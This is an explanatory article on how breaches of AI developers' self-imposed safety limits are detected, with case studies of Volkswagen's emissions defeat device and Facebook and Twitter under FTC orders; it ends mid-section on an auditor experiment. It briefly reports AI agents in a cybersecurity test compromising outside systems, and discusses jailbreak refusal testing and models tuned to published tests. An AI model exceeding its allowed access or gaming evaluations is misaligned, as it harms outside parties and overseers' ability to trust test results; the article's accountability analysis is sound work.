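# When a company quietly exceeds a limit it agreed to observe: AI developers and how breaches are found

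## Which limits AI companies set themselves, and what counts as breaking one

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models publish rules for their own conduct. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, keep the riskiest abilities away from the general public, and add safeguards as models grow more capable. The companies mostly wrote these rules themselves, and they hold most of the information that would show whether they follow the rules.

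A self-imposed limit is a restriction that a company adopts through its own policy, a public promise or an agreement. Companies sometimes exceed these limits without telling anyone. The problem is older than AI, and some of the longest-running cases involve a carmaker and several social networks.

### Four kinds of limit

A release gate is a check or approval that a company must complete before it deploys a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a gate based on two documents. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections and the evidence that they work. A panel of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI must seek this recommendation, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows top management to reject it, and a board committee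 oversees the decision.

A user-category limit excludes a class of users, such as children or armed forces. Meta's ban on users under 13 is a current example from social media. The best-known example among AI companies, a ban on military applications, has largely disappeared. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once had such a ban and gradually reversed it between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still limits the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but these limits restrict what military customers may do with a model and don't exclude them as customers.

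An access tier reserves a model, or its more dangerous abilities, for users the company has approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's two newest products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Mythos is for organisations that apply through a verification programme. The product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, mentions "a set of vetted organizations" and gives no maximum number.

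A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has promised extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's framework sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach that level.

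### How an if-then commitment works

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The core of these documents is the if-then commitment, and the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives its general form: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or development until they are.

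The same primer gives an example. The developer first picks the ability that will trigger the rule, such as advising a malicious user well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It then needs a way to test whether a model has this ability. Ideally, one group of novices would try to build the weapon with the model and another with only search engines and textbooks, and the developer would compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to manage the hard task, but the developer learns much less from a good score. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and apply the safeguards when results come close to the threshold.

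The safeguards in the example protect against users coaxing dangerous help out of the model and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer cannot provide these safeguards, it should not deploy or even store the model.

Such a promise can fail in two ways. A company may find the dangerous ability and release the model anyway. Or it may test so weakly that it never finds the ability, so the safeguards are never required and the company appears to have kept its word. In an October 2024 self-review, included in its public log of changes to its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

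Astra shows how much judgement goes into both the "if" and the "then". The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws and ran expert-led trials against a hardened browser and operating system. It settled the "if" only after these tests. On the "then", OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests compromised outside systems in what it calls the Hugging Face incident. It held back certain larger training runs for longer. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself decided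 that Astra's did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released the model on 3 September.

### Breach, drift, quiet revision and dispute

People often use "broke its promise" to mean four different things. To separate them, suppose a developer promises that at most 50 approved organisations will have access to a powerful model.

A breach is conduct outside a limit while that limit is still in force. Suppose a developer has capped its customers at 50 organisations, and a sales director who knows about the cap signs up a 51st. The company now has a contract, an account with a creation date and probably an email or two showing the new customer. Outsiders can't see the change because they don't have the customer list.

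Drift is a breach that grows by small steps, without anyone deciding to break the limit. For example, a company that has promised to limit how many organisations have access might leave trial accounts open after the trials end, then give a customer's partner firm its own login. By autumn, 63 organisations have access, which is over the limit, although each approval looks reasonable on its own. An investigator who searches the company's emails will not find anyone who chose to break the promise, because nobody added up the total. People outside the company still see no sign of the breach.

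In a quiet revision, the company weakens or removes the limit without clear public notice, so that later conduct no longer counts as a breach. For example, the developer changes "at most 50 approved organisations" on its website to "selected organisations". Staff can look up who approved the edit and when. An outsider who saved the old page can compare the two versions, but others can't tell from the current page that it changed. If 63 organisations had access the week before the edit, the company was still in breach that week.

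Companies also weaken their limits openly. Anthropic's earlier framework committed the company to safeguards regardless of what other developers did. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic and three other companies for weakening their pledges to pause, and called it a "moving goalpost". Even if that criticism is right, Anthropic's change was not quiet, because the company announced it and lists the earlier versions on its website. OpenAI's rewriting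 of its own framework was also public by August 2026, when *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported it.

The remaining disputes are about what the words mean. A bank with 30 subsidiaries could count as one organisation or as 31. The invented company may have a lawyer's memo that counts it as one, while a critic who learns the facts will count 31 and call it a breach. The two sides can agree on the facts and still argue indefinitely. Real frameworks contain such wording. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive might have crossed the threshold on one reading and be well short of it on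 the other. Anthropic chose the pace of progress. In its example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year by its measure of effective scale, doubling the pace means they improve 81-fold (nine times nine).

Sometimes it is unclear both what happened and what the limit means. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a US strike in Iran. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had kept the final decision.

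### How breaches come to light

Detection lag is the time from the start of a breach until someone able to act on it learns of it. Public detection lag is the time from the start of the breach until the public learns of it. If, under a limit of 50, a 51st organisation gets access on 1 March, a compliance manager notices on 1 June and a newspaper reports it on 1 December, the detection lag is 92 days and the public detection lag is 275. The engineer who created the account may have known on the first day, but that counts as detection only if the engineer had the power to act on it.

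A breach can come to light by several detection routes, and each needs its own evidence. For the 50-organisation promise they look like this:

| Detection route | Evidence it needs | Who holds that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal metrics | A current count of organisations with access, compared with the cap | The company |
| An employee | Sight of the count or the approvals, and knowledge of the promise | The company; the employee usually sees only a part |
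| An auditor | The full customer list, the access logs and the approvals | The company, which decides what to open |
| A regulator | The same records, and a legal power to demand them | The company, until the regulator uses that power |
| A journalist | A document, or people with direct knowledge | Employees and customers |
| Outside measurement | Traces visible without the company's help, such as customers' own announcements or saved web pages | Anyone who looks |

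The first four routes all depend on records that the company keeps. Outside measurement does not, but it suits some limits better than others. Anyone can check whether a developer published a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards, on the day of release. It is harder for outsiders to check whether the safety review finished before the launch decision, and they cannot count the customers of a restricted model. When Anthropic extended access to Mythos in June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported a total of about 200 organisations, but the company declined to name the new ones.

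Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, which will check whether it followed its main procedures but will not judge the results. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a pilot that brings in outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

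Anthropic's framework also lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously, and the company must investigate. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. Anthropic could therefore learn of a breach quickly, but the framework sets no deadline for telling the public.

### Why a number, an owner and a record matter

In its October 2024 self-review, Anthropic admitted that it had completed its latest evaluations three days past the three-month interval its policy set. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months. But the breach is very easy to prove, because anyone with the two dates can check whether more than three months passed. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", a three-day delay would not have broken it. Similarly, a company that limits access to "a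 set of vetted organizations" can admit 60 or 600 without breaking that limit.

A limit also needs someone whose job is to keep it. If nobody at the invented company has to count, each department can say it thought another was counting, and drift is likely. Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves development and deployment decisions, receives reports of noncompliance and interprets the policy. Because this gives one person a lot of authority, staff can also report to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

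Without records, a breach may be impossible to prove, even if the limit is a specific number and someone is responsible for it. Proving that a company exceeded a limit of 50 organisations requires access logs showing when the 51st gained access, and a copy of the wording in force on that date. Outsiders can preserve the wording, but the logs exist only if the company keeps them. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), part of a site that archives company policies, stores Anthropic's framework with a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the text.

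Holding a company accountable for a breach requires more than proof that it happened. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Numerical limits, designated owners and records help with the first two, but imposing consequences usually requires a contract or a law.

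### Which limits are law

Most of these limits began as promises, and many are still not legally binding. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary. Release gates and capability thresholds have the most legal backing because they appear in safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework since January 2026, and the EU AI Act adds safety duties for the most advanced models. OpenAI now keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. User-category limits and access tiers are more often only promises. They can become binding if a company writes them into a contract with a customer or partner, or accepts them in a consent order, which is a settlement with a regulator in which the company agrees to follow stated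 rules.

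## Volkswagen's diesel cars: a breach found by independent measurement

Volkswagen's limit was set by law from the start. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricts how much nitrogen oxides a car may emit because these gases harm people's health. A carmaker can't sell a model in the United States until the EPA has certified it. From model year 2009, Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars whose software turned the emissions controls fully on only during official tests. The company admitted this in September 2015, after university researchers drove two of the cars around California with measuring equipment on board.

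### What Volkswagen certified

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) explain the standard in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. Carmakers could certify each model in one of several classes, each with its own limit, as long as the average across all the cars they sold in a model year stayed within 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The class relevant here also had a limit of 0.07 grams per mile. A car had to meet it on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, while following a fixed pattern of speeds.

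Carmakers ran these tests themselves and sent the results to the government, according to *VW's US chief apologizes* (Office of Rep. DeGette). They also had to describe and justify any feature that could change how the emissions controls worked. If a feature weakened the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, it was legally a "defeat device" and the EPA would refuse the certificate.

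In a 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that it had hidden such a device from regulators. In 2006 its engine developers were working on a diesel for the American market, and their supervisors realised that a car that met the new limit would not attract enough American buyers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the speed pattern of the official test. When the pattern matched, the car ran in a mode that met the standard. Otherwise it ran with much weaker controls, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

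Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a larger 3.0-litre engine. These cars inject a urea solution into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, and the software made them inject less of it on the road than in emissions tests. Proper dosing would have required more frequent services and a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space.

### The road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the study that exposed the difference. European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the European limits on certain roads, and the council hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesels performed under American conditions. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of that team, said that "serendipity played a major role". He put the award at about $69,387, compared with a proposed budget of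 about $193,662 that included several options.

The team tested two cars and a light truck from model years 2012 and 2013. Thompson and colleagues call them Vehicles A, B and C. The university later confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The researchers checked all three vehicles for fault codes and found none. They then installed a portable instrument that measured exhaust gases while the vehicle was moving.

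The testers drove five routes: a motorway between Ontario, California, and Los Angeles, a hilly road up to Mount Baldy, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also ran the official test on the two Volkswagens in its laboratory.

| Vehicle | How it removes nitrogen oxides | Official laboratory test | Five road routes |
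|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | A trap that stores the gases and then breaks them down | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | No result | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

Vehicle A therefore emitted at least 30 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. A cold engine couldn't explain the difference, because the team started its road tests with the engine already warm, which should have lowered emissions. Faulty instruments were also unlikely, because the team had compared its portable equipment with the laboratory's.

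The researchers also drove Vehicle B between Los Angeles and Seattle, nearly 4,000 kilometres in all. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit, although they stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady speed.

The report did not accuse anyone of cheating. It suggested a technical reason why Vehicle A's emissions rose further while it was cleaning its soot filter, and it warned against generalising from three vehicles. This caution was reasonable because Vehicle C also went far over the limit on hills, so a high reading on the road did not prove that a manufacturer had installed a defeat device. The study showed a large gap between two measurements but did not establish its cause.

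### From the study to the admission

That took more than a year. The team's final report is dated 15 May 2014, but Volkswagen employees had learned of the results in March. According to the plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In April, an internal task force presented the study to one of them, along with the fines per car that Volkswagen could face if regulators discovered the device. ("Supervisors" here means senior employees below the company's management board.)

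CARB, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of its own. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap. Horn (2015), who ran Volkswagen's US business, later told Congress he had heard in 2014 of a specific plan to bring the cars into compliance.

Volkswagen responded by recalling cars to update their software. It told regulators and customers that the 2014 update would improve the cars, but the update also made the defeat device more precise. Some cars had been getting stuck in test mode on ordinary roads, and engineers suspected that this was damaging the exhaust system. The update added the angle of the steering wheel as a way to detect a test, because nobody turns the wheel when a car is on rollers.

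After the recall, CARB tested cars on the road again in spring 2015, and they still failed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six Volkswagen managers. The indictment also alleges that one manager proposed misleading explanations to give CARB, and wrote in June that the company needed "good arguments". These are allegations against individuals, whereas Volkswagen itself admitted the facts in the plea agreement.

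The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not sell without certification. Supervisors still approved a script that would keep the device hidden at a meeting with CARB on 19 August. An employee disobeyed and explained to CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road. On 3 September, a supervisor admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had only just learned of it. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

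About 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Worldwide, Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles (Hamann, 2015, *US Volkswagen chief admits knew of emissions problem in 2014*). The California Air Resources Board (CARB) rejected the recall plan that the company submitted after its admission (*Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). The first approved repairs followed in January 2017.

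That month Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total is roughly $7,300 for each affected American car, not counting the multi-billion-dollar settlement of June 2016. In March 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It also had to accept an independent compliance monitor for three years.

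### Why official tests missed it for seven years

According to the indictment, the first affected cars went on sale in July 2008, about seven years and two months before the formal admission. Supervisors who could have stopped the breach knew about it before the first sale, so the seven-year detection lag applies to the regulators, not to the company.

The main reason is that the official test was public and always the same. Volkswagen knew which pattern of speeds the regulators would use, so its engineers could write software to recognise it. The regulators measured the car's emissions during that pattern and inferred that they would be similar in other driving.

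More laboratory tests would not have exposed the cheating. The EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory, and a Volkswagen would have passed there too. Both Volkswagens in the West Virginia study passed in CARB's laboratory. At a congressional hearing in October 2015, a representative pointed out that a study costing less than $70,000 had uncovered the cheating. The EPA's Christopher Grundler replied that he would not blame his budget for missing it (Lincoln Daily News, 2015). The EPA also conceded at the hearing that it needed to test emissions in real-world driving, according to EESI (2015), an environmental policy group.

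Regulators accepted a false assurance from Audi about the 3.0-litre cars before tests exposed a defeat device in them. In January 2015, CARB refused to certify the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the smaller cars. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In September, after Volkswagen's admission about the smaller engine, CARB and the EPA told carmakers that they would add tests beyond the standard ones. These tests exposed the device in under six weeks. California Air Resources Board's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc* (2015) reported evidence of it by early November. Volkswagen denied it on 2 November, but Audi representatives admitted it to the EPA on 19 November.

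### What employees and suppliers knew

Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software, and some objected. The plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice quotes an engineer who warned colleagues in May 2006 that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form for the American project. That autumn, other engineers took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He decided to continue and essentially told those present not to get caught.

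Concerns came up again at a heated meeting in October 2007, where his successor allowed the project to proceed. In 2012, engineers used a document to explain the software to two supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document. Some employees raised concerns again when the steering-wheel function came up for approval, and one of the two supervisors authorised it in April 2013.

At least one supplier also knew. Employees of a Berlin engineering firm, which the plea agreement calls "Company A", helped to create the software. Volkswagen owned half of the firm and was its largest customer, so the firm was poorly placed to act as an independent check.

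The plea agreement does not explain why nobody told a regulator sooner, and it mentions no employee or supplier who did so before August 2015. It does show that the engineers' objections went to managers who had the power to approve the software and did. Many of the people who understood the device had also helped to build or hide it, so speaking out could have exposed them to prosecution. As the admission approached, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents to protect themselves as well as the company. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files.

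When the employee finally spoke, CARB already had road measurements that Volkswagen could not explain, and the 2016 models were at stake. The measurements alone had not been enough to identify the software, but they gave regulators a specific question to keep asking. Because regulators could withhold certificates, Volkswagen risked being unable to sell those models if it kept avoiding the answer.

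### Which AI limits outsiders can test in the same way

The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission, emails or source code, because anyone who can get hold of a car can measure its exhaust.

Outsiders can test a released AI model's behaviour in a similar way. For example, researchers with an ordinary account could check the 91.5% refusal rate OpenAI reported for Astra by writing their own forbidden requests and counting the refusals. They would need to keep the requests private until the test was over, because a developer can prepare a model for a published test, either deliberately or, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, by accident.

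Most leading AI models are harder for outsiders to test than a car, which stays with its owner. They run on the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model or close a tester's account. A careful tester would therefore record the model version, the date and every answer. Models behind an access tier, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are harder still to test, because outsiders need the company's approval first.

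Outsiders can't check other limits by testing the product, the way they measured Volkswagen's exhaust. Testing a released model cannot show how a company uses a more capable one internally. It can't reveal a customer list either, because the model would give the same answers even if its developer had far exceeded a cap of 50 organisations.

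## Facebook and Twitter under their agreements with the US Federal Trade Commission

Facebook's users could check their own privacy settings, but they had nothing like the West Virginia team's portable instruments to show them what data left Facebook's servers for other companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026, tried to solve this problem with outside assessors. Its consent orders required Facebook and Twitter to hire one regularly and to be honest about privacy. According to the US government, both companies then broke their orders for years. Facebook's assessor passed the company three times during that period.

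### What the orders required

The FTC had accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled without admitting it had broken the law, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) bound the company for at least 20 years. Facebook could not misrepresent how much control users had over their information, or how much of it other companies could get. Before sharing non-public information in a way that materially exceeded a user's privacy settings, it had to tell the user clearly, outside its privacy policy, and get express consent.

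Facebook also had to run a privacy programme, which meant putting named employees in charge, identifying risks, setting up controls and testing them. An outside professional, hired by Facebook and approved by an FTC official, had to assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years. The assessor had to certify that the controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC. It kept the later ones and had to hand them over within ten days if the FTC asked.

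The order strengthened the FTC's power to penalize Facebook. When a member of the public urged it to fine the company, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek civil penalties for the original conduct, but could do so if Facebook violated the order.

A year earlier, Twitter had accepted an order that prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices, according to the FTC. The Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy* reports that Twitter also had to undergo regular outside assessments, as did Google and Uber under their own settlements.

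### How apps collected data about users' friends

Outside developers could build games, quizzes and other apps that connected to Facebook. Suppose Ana let only her friends see her posts, and her friend Ben installed a quiz app. Facebook would ask Ben for permission, but nobody would ask Ana. Facebook would then let the developer collect data about both of them, including Ana's birthday, photos, work history and relationship details. To prevent this, Ana would have had to find a setting on a separate page about apps, which someone who never used apps had little reason to open.

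This practice was part of the FTC's original case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook continued it after the order. Facebook settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial, although several quote the company's own documents.

Around the time of the order, Facebook added a warning to its privacy page that friends could share a user's information with apps. According to the complaint, Facebook removed the warning from the desktop site about four months after the order took effect, while the sharing continued.

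In September 2013 Facebook audited a set of apps and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data, roughly 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee wrote that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". The company had decided in August 2013 to end developers' access to friends' data, but most developers kept that access until April 2015.

At a conference in April 2014, Facebook announced that people would have to choose for themselves to share their data with an app, but it didn't tell users that existing apps would keep their access for another year. After that year, more than two dozen developers still had access under private arrangements. Facebook had given a few of them access as a test and left it on until June 2018, which looks like inattention. But someone had to decide to take other steps, such as removing the warning.

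The complaint also alleges that money influenced which developers kept their access. In 2013, Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders to confirm they needed the data. When developers broke its rules, the penalty depended partly on how much they were worth to Facebook.

### What PwC reported

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. In a covering letter for the first assessment, Facebook (2013) told the FTC that a 13-person team had spent fifteen weeks on site and held more than 65 meetings. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. It reached the same conclusion in 2015 and 2017, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sued the FTC for the records.

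By 2017, Facebook knew about a serious misuse of its data. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had built a survey app that about 270,000 people used. The app also collected data on their friends, reaching as many as 87 million people in total, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook's executives learned of this in December 2015, according to Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress, reported in CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*. Facebook did not tell the affected users at the time, and it is unclear from PwC's report whether anyone told the assessors.

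| Period PwC assessed | PwC's conclusion | What was happening at Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to February 2013 | Controls effective | Facebook removes the warning about apps |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | Controls effective | The internal audit finds heavy use of friends' data; Kogan's app collects data |
| February 2015 to February 2017 | Controls effective | Selected developers keep their access; executives learn about Cambridge Analytica |
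| February 2017 to February 2019 | Controls not effective | The scandal becomes public and the FTC investigates |

In 2015 and 2017, the FTC asked whether PwC's assessments had properly covered companies that Facebook had bought. According to EPIC's records, the FTC accepted the written replies without further inquiry. Its questions were reasonable, but they did not concern apps.

### The 2018 reports and the 2019 settlement

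The public learned about the transfer to Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, through press reports and a statement from Facebook. The FTC announced an investigation on 26 March, citing the press reports. Facebook also investigated how developers had used its data but could not establish where most of it had gone. According to the complaint, the company had no organised system for tracking data after developers collected it.

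Unlike the first three, PwC's next report found that Facebook had not properly authorised developers or set up an adequate procedure for handling privacy incidents, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC said it could not complete the assessment, but would have found the controls ineffective if it had. Facebook received the report in June 2019, more than a year after the scandal broke.

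The next month Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) called this the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. The government alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and had failed to run a reasonable privacy programme. It did not allege a breach of the express-consent rule, which exempted some information that another user passed on.

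The settlement also changed how Facebook had to make and document privacy decisions:

- Facebook must review the privacy effects of every new or changed product before launch and record its decisions.
- Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that Facebook is following its privacy programme. They face personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.
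- If an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report it to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it.
- The assessor must gather and test evidence independently and cannot rely mainly on what management asserts. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Both dissenters thought it did not go far enough, and privacy groups complained that it created a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's business model.

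Part of the dispute was about the wording of the 2012 order. Facebook had given device makers such as Apple and Samsung special access to profile information, sometimes including data from friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports Facebook's defence that these companies were "service providers", which the order exempted. If that was correct, the order allowed the access, even though few users would have expected it.

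A different firm, Protiviti, carried out the first assessment under the new rules. It concluded that the main elements of an effective programme were now in place but that their "maturity and completeness vary", according to MLex. Protiviti also found specific gaps and weaknesses, which Facebook and the FTC blacked out in the released version. The FTC later sought to revise the settlement, and in January 2024 a judge refused to halt that effort while Meta, Facebook's parent company, appealed (Law360, *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc*).

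### Twitter's use of security data for advertising

Twitter's breach was simpler. In 2013 it began asking users for a phone number or e-mail address to improve account security, according to IT World Canada's *FTC charges Twitter with using account security data to sell targeted ads*. Twitter could use these details to confirm a login, reset a password or unlock an account.

Twitter also sold advertising using the phone numbers that users had provided for security. Advertisers supplied lists of phone numbers, either their own customers' or ones bought from a data broker, and Twitter matched these against its users' numbers so that the advertisers could show ads to those people. Two of its advertising services, Tailored Audiences and Partner Audiences, did this, according to EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data*. Users who saw these ads had no way of knowing that their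 security details had been used to target them.

The practice came to light in 2019, when Twitter disclosed it, according to Pixel Envy's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising*. By then Twitter had been under its consent order for about eight years. More than 140 million users had provided a phone number or e-mail address based on the misleading explanation. The National Law Review dates the violation of the order from 2014, a year after the requests began.

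In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, or slightly more than a dollar per affected user. The penalty was about 3% of its annual revenue, according to CBS News. Twitter also had to tell users what it had done, stop profiting from the data and offer secure login methods that did not need a phone number.

The 2019 complaint alleges that Facebook did much the same thing, using phone numbers for advertising from at least November 2015 after people had provided them to secure their logins. In April 2016 the FTC reviewed a different Facebook product, Account Kit, and warned that a link to a general policy was not enough to tell people that the company might use their login data for ads. The FTC had therefore identified the risk in a product Facebook showed it, while the company was allegedly already doing something similar elsewhere.

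### Why the assessments passed

An obvious explanation is that Facebook chose and paid PwC, though there is no direct evidence that PwC softened its findings to keep Facebook's business. An assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset its client, and in 2018 FTC commissioner Terrell McSweeny acknowledged to the Daily Herald that it was a "struggle" to make such assessments truly independent. Facebook was still the client when PwC issued its adverse report in 2019, but by then the FTC was investigating and the failures were public.

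The scope of the assessment Facebook commissioned from PwC probably mattered at least as much. The order required an assessment of the privacy programme. It did not require the assessor to decide whether Facebook was following the rules that protected Ana, which barred it from misleading users and required it to obtain their express consent. PwC therefore examined whether Facebook had a programme with working controls, and a company can have such a programme even if its settings page misleads people.

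Facebook also wrote the criteria for the assessment. Its management made nine statements about its privacy programme, and PwC tested the controls that Facebook had listed under each. One statement was that Facebook gave personal information to developers only "with the implicit or explicit consent of the individual". A default setting that Ana had never seen could arguably count as implicit consent. PwC judged the controls effective "based upon" the programme described in these statements.

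Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, describes how this process can be circular, with the assessor certifying a privacy programme on the basis of management's own assertion that it is reasonable. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar. She also quotes an example in which an assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor tries to create an account with a weak one. In 2012 the FTC had told the public that Facebook would undergo "privacy audits", which suggested the more demanding check.

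Besides reading management's statements, PwC interviewed staff, observed how controls worked and inspected samples of evidence. Outsiders can't judge how thorough this was, because the released version of the first assessment leaves out the tests and results, which take up 56 of the 79 pages.

The assessors also relied on Facebook to tell them what to examine. According to the complaint, Facebook never told PwC that it treated valuable developers more leniently when they broke its rules. Gray argues that assessments based on management's statements rarely find problems that the company itself has overlooked. At Facebook, however, some managers had already seen the problem in their own figures. An assessor could have found the exceptions that remained after April 2015 by asking for a list of every developer with access to friends' data and comparing it with the April 2014 announcement.

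### An experiment with pollution auditors

It is hard to tell from Facebook's case how much it matters who pays the assessor, because nobody knows what an assessor paid by someone else would have reported. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them.

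Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly selected about half of them for the new rules. These plants were assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

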